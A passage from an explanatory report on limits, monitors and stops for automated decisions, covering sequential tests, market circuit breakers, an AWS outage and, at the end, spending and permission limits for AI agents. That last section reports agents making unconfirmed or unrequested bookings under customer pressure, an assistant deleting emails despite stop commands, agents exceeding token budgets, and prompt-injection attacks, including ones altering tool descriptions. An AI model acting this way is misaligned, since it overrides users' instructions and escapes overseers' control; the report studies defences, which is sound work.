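The rate might instead settle at 2%, which costs an extra £200 an hour. A CUSUM designed to detect 5% would usually take more than a month to stop the system, and would do so partly by chance. The retailer can run a second CUSUM that compares 1% with 2%. Shin and colleagues show that an average of several such detectors keeps the same guarantee. With two detectors, each threshold rises by ln(2), or about 0.7. The second CUSUM then detects a 2% rate in about 13 days, while the first takes about two hours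 longer to detect 5% than it would alone.

### E-values and confidence sequences

The gambler's winnings in the fair game are an example of an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. An e-value of 1,000 is therefore strong evidence of a fault. An *e-process* is a running total of such winnings that averages at most 1 no matter when the gambler stops.

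Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a more general game. After each case, the monitor multiplies its winnings by:

1 + stake × (loss − tolerated loss)

The loss is a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor has to set the stake before it receives the loss. For the refund system, the loss is 1 for a wrong refund and 0 for a correct one, and the tolerated loss is 0.01. A stake of 4.04 gives multipliers of 5 and 0.96, as in Wald's test. But the loss could also be a fraction, such as the share of the refund that the customer wasn't owed. The stake could also change as evidence accumulates, so the retailer doesn't have to guess how bad a future fault will be.

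A *confidence sequence* presents similar evidence as a range. After each audit, the retailer might calculate a range of plausible error rates, such as 0.6% to 3.1%. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true rate, however many audits there are, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance. The system can stop once the whole range lies above the tolerated rate.

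These guarantees concern false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes that risk from the risk of missing an unsafe case. Missed cases need separate treatment because a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy any limit on false alarms but miss every unsafe case.

### Monitoring models in use

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) used confidence sequences to monitor models after release. It argued that an alarm should go off only when a change in the data makes the model perform worse, since many changes are harmless. The method needs true answers, which usually cost money to obtain.

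*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by adding answers from another model. At each step of the experiments, one case had a true answer and 15 did not. The second model supplied answers for those 15, and the method used the true answers to estimate the model's average error and correct for it.

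They tested it on a model that classified images, to which they gradually added noise, and on a language model that began receiving harder questions:

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with true and cheap answers | Alarm with true answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

On the images, a method that used no true answers never raised an alarm. With the language model, the share of false alarms stayed below the target when nothing had changed. The average time to an alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest second model to 450 with the strongest.

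The cheap answers cut the delay by a modest but useful 20% on images and 12% on questions. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a retailer that allowed only 1 in 1,000 would wait longer. Like Wald's test, the method is slower to detect a new fault after a long good record, because it tests the average error since monitoring began.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that releases changes to its language-model products on the basis of offline tests, without first running a full trial on users. The company audits some of the releases by running trials alongside them, and an e-process based on the results can trigger an automatic return to the old version. In simulations, 2.5% of runs reversed the release before anything had gone wrong, within the limit of 5%.

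That limit assumes the company knows certain quantities exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them. The retailer also has to estimate the refund system's usual error rate. If it found 20 errors in 2,000 old audits, the usual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. If the rate were really 2%, CUSUM would produce a false stop roughly every five weeks, even at a threshold of 11.4.

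Zhang and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by comparing a low estimate of the current error with a high estimate of the normal one. If the retailer similarly tests 1.5% against 5%, it needs about 44 hours instead of 28 to detect the drift. More audits before launch would reduce the uncertainty and remove some of this delay.

### When the truth is late or missing

Timans and colleagues' method assumes that the truth becomes known after each decision. But a retailer may have to wait two weeks for a kettle to reach the warehouse before anyone can tell whether it was broken. During that wait, the drift costs about £269,000 on top of the £22,000 lost while the score rises. Faster audits can't shorten the wait, so the retailer should also look for earlier evidence, such as a call to the courier.

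*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) covers risk decisions whose outcomes become known late. It recommends basing continuous monitoring on the same family of sequential tests, but its own evaluation uses simpler fixed thresholds.

Some audits may never produce a result. Suppose clerks audit a refund by asking the customer to send the goods back, and fraudsters never reply. If the clerks leave out unanswered requests, they miss the errors they are looking for, and the score never rises. They could count every unanswered request as an error, but honest customers also ignore messages. If 10% of them do, the apparent error rate is about 11% normally and 14.5% during the drift. These rates are so similar that detection takes nearly eight days.

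It would be better to select some claims for audit before paying them and to release the money when the goods arrive. Every customer then has a reason to reply, though ten honest customers an hour may have to wait for their refunds.

### Auditors who make the same mistake

An audit helps only if the auditor can recognise the error. If fraudsters use doctored photographs, a clerk who looks at the same photographs may approve the claims too. If the clerks catch half of the wrong refunds, they record an error rate of 2.5% during the drift. At that rate the score has almost no tendency to rise, so detection typically takes more than a week instead of 28 hours. If the clerks catch none of the errors, the audits only create false confidence.

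Using a language model as the auditor is cheaper, but the research on correlated errors found that different models often fail on the same cases. The provider may also change the model without notice, and if the new version is stricter, the refund software would appear to have become worse.

Li tested a way to tell these explanations apart. Before monitoring began, Li set aside 200 items that people had already graded. The AI grader then graded one of them after every fifth ordinary item. These items never change, so a shift in their grades must come from the grader. A second e-process was used to detect such a shift.

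In one test, Li replaced the grader with another version. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed it to the system being graded. A stricter grader was a better test, because the main monitor responded only to falls in grades and the first replacement had raised them. With the stricter grader, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second.

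Those results depended on checking the grader often. One simulation switched to a stricter grader, with only 50 pre-graded items and one check after every 20 ordinary items. The main monitor reached its threshold first in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset and all but two on the second, so the method wrongly attributed the change to the system.

The pre-graded items reveal changes in an auditor's grading, but not errors the auditor has made from the beginning, because the method compares each grade with the auditor's own starting point. To find those errors, the retailer can add claims it knows are fraudulent to the audit queue and count how many the clerks miss. It should also audit some claims using different evidence, such as the returned kettle instead of its photograph.

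### Faults in a small group

A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only a few customers. If the software wrongly approves every refund for one product line, which accounts for 10 of the 500 refunds an hour, the overall error rate rises only to about 3%. CUSUM then takes about six days to detect the fault, which costs £57,000 in that time.

The retailer could instead divide its products into ten groups, audit one refund an hour from each, and keep a score for each group as well as a combined one. Because the 11 scores share one allowance for false stops, each threshold rises by ln(11), or 2.4, to 13.8. The affected group's score reaches 13.8 after nine audits, or nine hours, by which time the retailer has lost £3,600. The combined score now takes about 33 hours to detect a general rise to 5%, five more than before.

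Li found a similar difference in an experiment where quality fell slightly on only one topic. A combined monitor never detected the fall, even when the main grader checked 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same number of checks.

Separate scores also help when the mix of cases changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes that such a change can alter measures of how well a credit model distinguishes between borrowers. If refunds for electronics normally have a higher error rate than those for clothes, a rush of electronics returns in January will raise the overall error rate even though the software is working as usual. A score that uses the normal rate for electronics would not rise.

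The retailer has to define these groups in advance, and it may not know which ones matter. In the UK child benefit case, one affected group was families who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to let auditors choose each case based on earlier results while keeping the limit on false alarms. After a random audit found one such family, the auditors could then have checked others with the same route.

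## What a stop costs and how to restart

A stop is also an automated decision, and it applies to everyone at once. If one mistaken condition stops the refund system when nothing is wrong, it delays 500 valid refunds an hour. A false stop is therefore a common-cause error too, and the retailer has to weigh these delays against the faults that stops prevent.

### Choosing a threshold

A sensitive condition catches a real fault sooner but produces more false stops. The retailer can compare settings by adding up the two costs over a year:

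Yearly cost = false stops × cost of each + real faults × exposure before the stop

Take the condition that counts refunds over £600 within ten minutes, and assume that the hundredfold error happens once a year. A false stop that lasts four hours holds up 2,000 refunds. If each delay costs the retailer £1 in phone calls and lost goodwill, the false stop costs £2,000.

| Large refunds needed to trigger a stop | False stops a year | Cost of false stops | Exposure in the real fault | Total |
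|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350 | £700,000 | £90 | £700,000 |
| 3 | 14 | £29,000 | £130 | £29,000 |
| 4 | 0.4 | £790 | £180 | £970 |
| 5 | 0.008 | £20 | £220 | £240 |
| 6 | Almost none | £0 | £260 | £260 |

Five is the cheapest setting. Waiting for one more large refund adds only £44 to the loss but makes false stops far rarer.

The choice is harder for the audits. With a CUSUM threshold of 6.91 instead of 11.4, the retailer detects the slow drift about 11 hours sooner and saves nearly £9,000 each time. But even if the usual error rate is exactly 1%, the lower threshold can produce about two false stops a year, which together cost about £4,000. The lower threshold is therefore worth using only if a drift begins more often than about once every two years. The retailer can't know that in advance, so it has to choose the threshold using an estimate of how often drifts begin.

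The table leaves out the effect of false stops on staff. A manager using the three-refund setting would clear about 14 false stops for every real one. When a real one came, the manager might well restart the system without checking it, much as software users come to approve permission requests without reading them.

### What to do with the waiting cases

Once the system has stopped, claims keep arriving, and something has to happen to them. The usual choices are:

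| Safe state | In the refund system | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Ask the customer to claim again later | Some never will |
| Queue | Hold the claim until the restart | A backlog builds up |
| Hand to staff | Clerks decide each claim | A full day's claims need 200 clerks |
| Continue at a reduced rate | Pay at most £2,000 an hour | The fault continues, though more slowly |
| Keep the last correct decision | Decide claims by last week's version of the rules | The old version may be out of date |

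When an automated refund system stops, claims can wait in a queue while a few clerks handle the urgent ones. For another system, the right choice depends on what happens to people while it is stopped. An idle order router costs a broker its commissions, but its customers can usually trade through another broker. If Knight Capital had stopped its router early, it would have given up a morning's business and avoided most of its $460 million loss.

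When a stop affects benefit payments, paying nothing can be the worst outcome, because a family that misses a payment may be unable to buy food. The agency should therefore keep the last correct decision in force and halt only new suspensions. This will cost the agency money, because some of the people it keeps paying will turn out to be ineligible, but it can stop those payments later.

Whether a drug pump should stop after a fault can depend on the drug. A pump that gives an opioid on request can usually pause, because too much can stop a patient's breathing, and a patient in pain can call a nurse. A pump that steadily delivers a drug to maintain blood pressure can't stop, because the patient could deteriorate within minutes. It should sound an alarm and continue at the last rate that a nurse confirmed, since the fault may have set the last rate in the pump's memory.

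### Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

In an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, automation caused the original fault and protective automation later made the effects worse. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence, with times in US Pacific time.

At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, the address record for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region became empty. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs look up its address record to find its servers, so they could no longer make new connections to it.

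One program plans such records, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. That night one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's record, it was replacing a newer plan with an older one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, deleted the plan that had just been applied, and every address disappeared with it. Much the same error occurs when two refund servers share a cap and rely on a total that has since changed. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers stepped in and restored it by 2:25 a.m.

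The outage continued after its original cause was gone. AWS's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, manages its physical servers through *leases*, permissions that expire unless a central program renews them. Renewal depended on the DynamoDB database, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When the database returned, the central program tried to re-establish them all, but it had so many to process that attempts timed out before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

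That produced another backlog, this time of network settings for new virtual machines. AWS runs load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers, and an automatic health checker removes any equipment that seems to have failed. The checker was testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment failed one check and passed the next. The repeated changes overloaded the checker, and its delays triggered an automatic *failover*, a switch away from equipment that appears to have broken. This took working capacity out of service and left some customers without enough to carry their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m.

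DynamoDB's address record was faulty for less than three hours, but EC2 didn't fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after engineers restored the record.

### Limits on the protection itself

Removing a server from service is a kind of adverse decision, and a faulty health checker can repeat it as fast as any other program. AWS said it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

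Suppose ten servers share a load that needs at least seven. A sensible limit would let the checker remove three. If the checker reports six failures at once, either six servers have broken or the checker is faulty. The limit keeps the service running if the checker is wrong. If the six failures are real, the limit leaves three broken servers in use, but the four working ones couldn't have carried the load anyway. The retailer could set a similar limit on software that locks the accounts of suspected fraudsters. If the software normally locks five accounts a day, a person should have to approve the fiftieth lock in a day.

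A protection can also fail by returning a wrong answer rather than no answer. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass a system holding account data if that system failed to respond properly. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Failing closed wouldn't have helped, because it would also have locked them out. Before relying on any check, an organisation should decide what happens if the check doesn't respond, approves everything or rejects everything.

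When many systems rely on expiring permits, their renewal requests can overload a monitor that has just come back from an outage. The refund system's 60-second permit works much like AWS's leases. After an hour's outage, the monitor can immediately renew the permit for one refund system, but 100,000 systems would all request renewal at the same time. The monitor therefore has to accept requests no faster than it can finish them. AWS plans a similar change to part of EC2, where it will limit incoming work according to the length of the queue.

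### When people can see a halt coming

Share traders can see exactly how close a market is to a halt, unlike the retailer's customers, who don't know how close the refund system is to stopping. A *market-wide circuit breaker* suspends trading when a share index falls by a set percentage. Many of these halts end automatically after a few minutes, so they are more like caps than stops, but circuit breakers are still the best-studied case of people reacting to a halt before it happens.

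China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes the four trading days that followed. On 4 January, the first of these, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Within seven minutes of trading resuming, it fell to the 7% threshold and the market closed. On 7 January it reached the two thresholds at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for only about 13 minutes. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

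Many people blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it on. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason traders might do this. Investors can't sell during a halt, and the risk of being stuck makes shares less attractive to hold, so prices have to fall further to attract buyers as a halt approaches. In the paper's data on US index futures (contracts that track the share index), price swings grew as the market neared the threshold, which fits the theory. But large falls tend to come with large swings anyway, so the effect of the threshold is hard to isolate.

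Jian and colleagues addressed that problem by comparing the four days in January with a period when the index moved far enough to trigger a circuit breaker but none was in place. In January, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5% threshold, but prices were no more likely to fall from one minute to the next, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. In the comparison period, the distance from the threshold made no significant difference to the chance of a jump. The result rests on only ten jumps in the 624 minutes of trading that they analysed under the rule.

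Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that China's market-wide trading halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares near their individual price ceilings. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings on prices was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the threshold for a market-wide halt.

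The contrary evidence comes mostly from the United States, where a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halted trading four times in March 2020. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their advisers, reviewed these halts. After each halt the index fell further but never reached the next threshold, at 13%. On another day that month it fell 6% and rose again before reaching 7%. The group concluded that neither the 7% nor the 13% threshold had attracted prices. The market didn't approach the 20% threshold, which ends trading for the day, and the group drew no conclusion about it.

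Three of those four halts began within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after one second, so there was little trading beforehand to study. Exchanges also have an interest in defending their own rules. But *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports a more direct test, in which traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found wider price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

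Both sets of findings could be right, because the thresholds differed. China's were only two percentage points apart in an already volatile market, and the higher one closed the market for the day. Anyone who still held shares after the 5% halt had good reason to sell before the market closed. Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that volatile markets need wider thresholds and that a tight one "could backfire".

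Automatic halts can become frequent when a market grows more volatile. South Korea's *sidecar*, which suspends computer-driven orders for five minutes after a sharp move, was triggered 43 times in the main share market between January and 29 July 2026, compared with 60 times from 2000 to 2025, according to Money Today (2026). Critics told The Korea Times that traders may rush to place orders before a suspension, and that orders may build up during it and flood in afterwards.

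Chen also advises regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on price alone. A theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, similarly finds that triggering halts by volatility weakens the magnet effect. For the retailer, the equivalent is to compare payments with approved claims. If customers heard that refunds might stop at noon, they would hurry to claim, and the hourly total would rise towards its limit. Payments would still match approvals, so a stop based on that comparison would not trigger.

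### Restarting the refund system

Suppose the double payment begins at midnight, the hourly limit stops the system at 12:42 a.m., and a manager arrives at 8. The retailer can restart in four steps:

1. *Find the cause.* Engineers correct the software and run the held claims through it with payments switched off, to confirm that each claim produces one payment. If they can't find the cause, they go back to a version that worked or leave the claims with clerks.
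2. *List every affected case and reverse it.* The bank's records show about 350 duplicates, worth £14,000, and staff ask the recipients to return the money. They also remove any duplicates from the queue. After a fault that refused valid claims, they would reopen every refusal since it began, including those that nobody had disputed.
3. *Have a named person authorise the restart.* That person records the cause, the correction and the reasons for restarting. It shouldn't be the engineer who made the faulty change or a manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds.
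4. *Start with a low cap.* The system pays up to £2,000 in the first hour, about 50 refunds, and a clerk checks each one. If all is well, the cap doubles each hour to £16,000 and then returns to the normal £28,000.

Knight's engineers made their fault worse by removing code while the router was trading. When payments are off, a wrong guess in the first step only causes a delay.

Fifty correct refunds are enough to show that the double payment has stopped, because it affected every claim. They are weaker evidence that there are no rarer errors. If 5% of refunds were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time, so the ordinary audits have to continue.

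The retailer also has to plan how to clear the backlog. By 8 a.m. it is holding about 3,650 valid refunds, worth £146,000, and under the low caps this grows to £196,000 by noon. If payments then run just below the normal limit, they exceed new claims by about £8,000 an hour, and the queue clears at around 12:30 p.m. the next day. That day's payments come to about £580,000, which is above the daily cap of £520,000. The person who authorises the restart therefore has to raise the daily cap for that day, to, say, £600,000, so that the recovery doesn't cause a second interruption.

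While a queue clears, urgent cases should go first. During its outage, AWS held back background tasks in one service so that requests with someone waiting for a reply could get through. It also switched off worldwide the automation that had emptied the address record, and said it would correct the fault and add protections before turning the automation back on.

Stock exchanges also restart in stages. During the March 2020 halts, several US exchanges accepted new orders but held them in a queue. Each share then reopened with an auction, which matches waiting orders at a single price. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, according to the MWCB Working Group. Since October 2020, trading in index futures has resumed five minutes before trading in shares, to give investors a price for reference.

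### How limits decay

A limit can stop working properly even if nobody changes it. The first US circuit breaker, introduced in 1988, halted trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, which was then 12%. By October 1997 the threshold had been raised to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The breaker halted trading that month, and a second halt closed the market early when the fall reached about 7%. Exchanges replaced points with percentages in 1998 and set the lowest threshold at 10%. In May 2010 the index fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The exchanges later lowered the threshold to 7%. Similarly, a cap in pounds becomes too tight as a company's sales grow.

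More often, people loosen limits. Suppose the retailer's manager raises the hourly cap by 10% after each false stop. Four increases raise the cap from £28,000 to £41,000, so the double payment, at £40,000 an hour, usually no longer triggers a stop. Each increase looked reasonable, and nobody decided to give up protection against duplicates. Before approving an increase, the manager should recalculate what each known fault would cost under the new cap.

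Exceptions have a similar effect. A sales team might get its largest business customers exempted from the £600 limit during a busy week, and the exemption stays because nobody has a reason to remove it. A year later, the largest refunds are the only ones with no limit. Overrides that expire automatically, like Google's, prevent this because someone has to justify each renewal. Perot and Schulman also describe tying an override to particular equipment or a particular kind of action, so that an urgent repair doesn't loosen other limits. They treat the limits as software that can be faulty, and they test changes and introduce them gradually.

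A stop that nobody has used may also fail for reasons its written plan doesn't show. In March 2020, the Chicago futures exchange CME learned of each stock market halt on a conference call and then halted its own trading by hand. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded during the delays across the four halts. A timed drill would reveal such a delay before a real halt.

Drills should cover the restart too. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse the morning after a 20% fall, US exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening. They agreed on common procedures in March 2020, the month of the four halts. AWS is building tests for the recovery process that collapsed during its outage. The retailer could stop its refund system on purpose one quiet night, with the usual manager on leave. It could then time how long the remaining staff take to find the person who can authorise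 a restart, and then to clear the queue and return the cap to £28,000.

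## Limits on AI agents

The refund software only decides whether to pay or refuse each claim it receives. An AI agent that runs on a language model receives a goal and a set of *tools*, which are programs it can call to search, pay, send or delete. It chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one.

Suppose the retailer replaces its software with an agent that handles whole complaints. The agent can look up orders, pay refunds, edit customer records, send emails and start other agents to help. One complaint may take three actions and another sixty, so a normal hour's activity is harder to define. Many of the agent's actions, such as deleting a customer's record, also cost nothing, so a cap in pounds doesn't limit them.

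A single instruction can also lead an agent to start many sub-agents, each with its own allowance. If a manager writes "contact everyone who bought the kettle", the agent might start 100. The easiest place to write a limit is the *prompt*, the text that tells the model what to do, but nothing enforces a limit written there.

### A limit in the prompt is only a request

A prompt might include the instruction "never refund more than £600 without approval". The model processes that instruction along with the rest of the conversation, including the customer's arguments against it.

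Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested such a rule with simulated airline customers and an agent instructed to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The agent followed the rule when customers cooperated. Sikaroudi then had each customer push back at the first request for confirmation, with words such as "just do it and stop asking". An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks, and one running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. In one task, the agent made a booking that the customer had never asked for.

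Concordat, a software library, enforces the rule from outside the model. It keeps the booking tools off the model's list of tools until the customer's latest message contains a yes, and it rejects any earlier attempt to use them. With Concordat, neither model made an unconfirmed change, and the number of completed tasks didn't differ significantly. The library's definition of "yes" would also accept "yes, but not that one". The test used the same definition, which guaranteed the perfect score, so the rate at which the ordinary agent broke its rule is more informative.

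Those breaches were also hard to see afterwards. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as expected. A retailer that checked only the final refund would miss the same kind of breach.

A stop command sent to the agent as a message has the same weakness. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an assistant called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after it had worked well on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued despite her commands to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. An off switch has to cut off the agent's access, for instance by cancelling its password.

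### A budget with an outside monitor

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. (These tokens are unrelated to the token bucket that can limit refunds.) *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving every job a formal specification that lists the tools the agent may use, sets budgets for tokens, calls, searches, money and time, and defines what counts as success. The job ends when any one budget runs out.

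The system tells the agent how much of each budget remains so that the agent can economise. This does not force the agent to stay within budget, and Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets. The system therefore also has a monitor outside the agent, which adds up the agent's usage after each action and halts the agent when a budget is exhausted, whatever the model does.

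The monitor can still act too late, because nobody knows how many tokens a call to the model will use until the call is over. Suppose an agent has used 39,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget. The monitor sees that 1,000 remain and allows another call. If that call uses 12,000, the total reaches 51,000 before the monitor can halt anything. In general:

Largest possible total = budget + largest single action

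In one experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. If ten agents draw on one budget at the same moment, they can exceed it by ten actions instead of one.

An organisation can allow for this by setting the budget one action below the true maximum or by limiting the size of each action in advance. Concordat limits the length of the model's next response to the number of tokens left. Payments are easier to control because the amount is known in advance, so a gate that reserves each refund before paying it doesn't overshoot the budget.

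Ye and Tan tested their system on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, another reviewed it, and they repeated this until the reviewer was satisfied. Each pair attempted every problem twice, once with limits and once with far looser ones:

| | With limits | Without a token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
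| Standard deviation | About 3,200 | About 73,000 |
| Problems solved | 37 | 42 |

The fall in the standard deviation matters more for limiting harm than the 90% fall in average use, because without a budget a few runs used enormous numbers of tokens. The difference of five solved problems could be due to chance, but a test with 70 problems can't rule out that the budget reduces the number solved.

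The experiment doesn't show which limit produced the saving. With limits, the average run used only 7% of its token budget, so the monitor must rarely have stopped a run for exceeding it. The lower maximum number of rounds and the reminders in the prompt probably account for most of the saving.

In a smaller experiment, agents wrote messages for 24 emergencies. The agents with limits used 23% fewer tokens, and their messages were about as good. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything. A third experiment gave an agent 50 logic puzzles under three settings. It solved 70% when it had to answer quickly without extended reasoning and 86% with more time and moderate-length reasoning. Too tight a budget therefore makes an agent less accurate.

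### Limits taken from the user's request

A fixed budget suits similar jobs, but the same agent may have to book a flight and then pay suppliers. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets new limits for every task.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay three suppliers no more than $200 each. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the request into rules: the permitted recipients, a limit of $200 per payment and a total of three payments. Ordinary code then checks every action against those rules and blocks any that break them.

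RATION also sets limits that the user didn't mention, based on past runs of similar tasks. It allows only the tools that such tasks normally need, and sets thresholds at the 95th percentile for total tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outsider, and tokens. When the agent is about to exceed a threshold, RATION holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. This is a soft limit that the agent itself can override. After four such interventions, a threshold of 20 calls rises above 100.

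Du and colleagues tested the system mainly against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. They added the limits one group at a time on a benchmark called AgentDyn:

| Limits in force | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Recipients and per-action limits from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% |
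| Also totals from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The limits on totals stopped more than half of the attacks that got past the limits on single actions. The thresholds from past runs stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. On two other benchmarks, RATION stopped nearly every attack. On DTap, the hardest of the four, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%.

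Attackers who know about a defence usually succeed more often. In DTap's telecom tasks, 6.4% of standard attacks succeeded against RATION, compared with 15.7% of attacks optimised to defeat it. Most of the successful ones altered the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION trusts. Restoring the original descriptions before each run lowered the success rate to 1.2%.

In one test with no attacker, a web address that the user had named returned a "not found" error. The unprotected agent then did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, such as trying addresses it had no permission to explore. The best rival defence reduced this to 25%, and RATION reduced it to zero. All these results come from RATION's developers, who work at or with the AI company Perplexity.

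RATION assumes that the person making the request is entitled to set the limits. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but the retailer's requests come from customers. If a customer writes "please refund my £4,000 kettle", a limit taken from the request would be £4,000. The retailer has to take its limits from its own order records and apply the £600 maximum whatever the customer says.

### One hundred agents with £50 each

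Suppose the retailer runs 100 complaint agents and gives each a cap of £50 an hour. Together they can spend £5,000 an hour, or £120,000 a day, without any agent exceeding its cap.

Because the agents run on the same model with the same prompt, a single error could make all of them spend up to their caps in the same hour.

The remedy is to add a shared cap to the individual ones. If the agents normally spend £400 an hour between them, the retailer might set it at £600. One agent can still spend £50 on an expensive complaint, but all 100 together can't spend more than £600 an hour. The individual caps are still useful because without them a single faulty agent could use up the £600 and hold up the other 99. Even with individual caps, 12 faulty agents could use up the shared cap.

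Sub-agents make the problem worse. If every new agent receives a fresh £50 and can start others, there is no ceiling at all. Both Agent Contracts and Concordat therefore make an agent divide its own budget:

Total of the sub-agents' budgets ≤ parent's budget

A parent agent with £50 might give £20 to one sub-agent and £15 to another, and keep £15 for itself. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve and returning any unused budget to the shared pool. They tested this with three agents that researched 50 topics, and the budgets handed out never exceeded the total available. But one agent in the test used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000, so dividing a budget correctly doesn't guarantee that each agent will stay within its share.

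The code that divides a budget among agents can also contain bugs. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 50,000 tokens could give a sub-agent −10,000 and end up with 60,000. The same version kept running after a dollar budget was used up. Sikaroudi fixed both bugs in version 0.0.4.

The retailer's gate needs the same check. If it accepted a refund of −£500, the running total would fall by £500 and the gate would allow another £500 of payments.

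### Wallets and payment mandates

When an agent buys things, the payment provider can enforce spending limits that the agent can't change. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers wallets for agents. By default, a wallet can send up to 100 USDC a month. Owners who set their own limits must set caps per transaction, day, week and month, each at least as large as the one before.

With caps of 20, 40, 80 and 100 USDC, a faulty agent could lose 40 USDC on the first day and 100 USDC in the month. If only the daily cap of 40 USDC applied, it could lose 1,200 USDC in a 30-day month.

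The wallet's limits also have gaps. On a blockchain, an owner can *approve* another program to withdraw up to a set sum later. Circle counts the full sum against the caps at the time of the approval, but existing approvals stay valid, and the other program can use them outside Circle without any check. The caps also cover only USDC and its euro equivalent, so Circle recommends adding a list of the programs that the agent may call. Changing a limit requires a code sent by email, so an agent that can read that inbox could raise its own cap.

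Card purchases are harder to limit because the agent, the shop and the card provider may belong to different organisations. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a standard for these purchases. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its login standards.

For a purchase made while the user is away, AP2 works as follows:

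1. The user signs an *open mandate*, a digital document that lists conditions, such as which goods the agent may buy, from whom and for how much.
2. The agent finds something suitable and signs a *closed mandate* for that exact purchase.
3. The provider of the card details checks the payment against the user's conditions before releasing them.
4. The merchant checks the goods against the conditions before completing the sale.

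Both checks have to run in ordinary code, even if the merchant or the card provider uses a language model elsewhere. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

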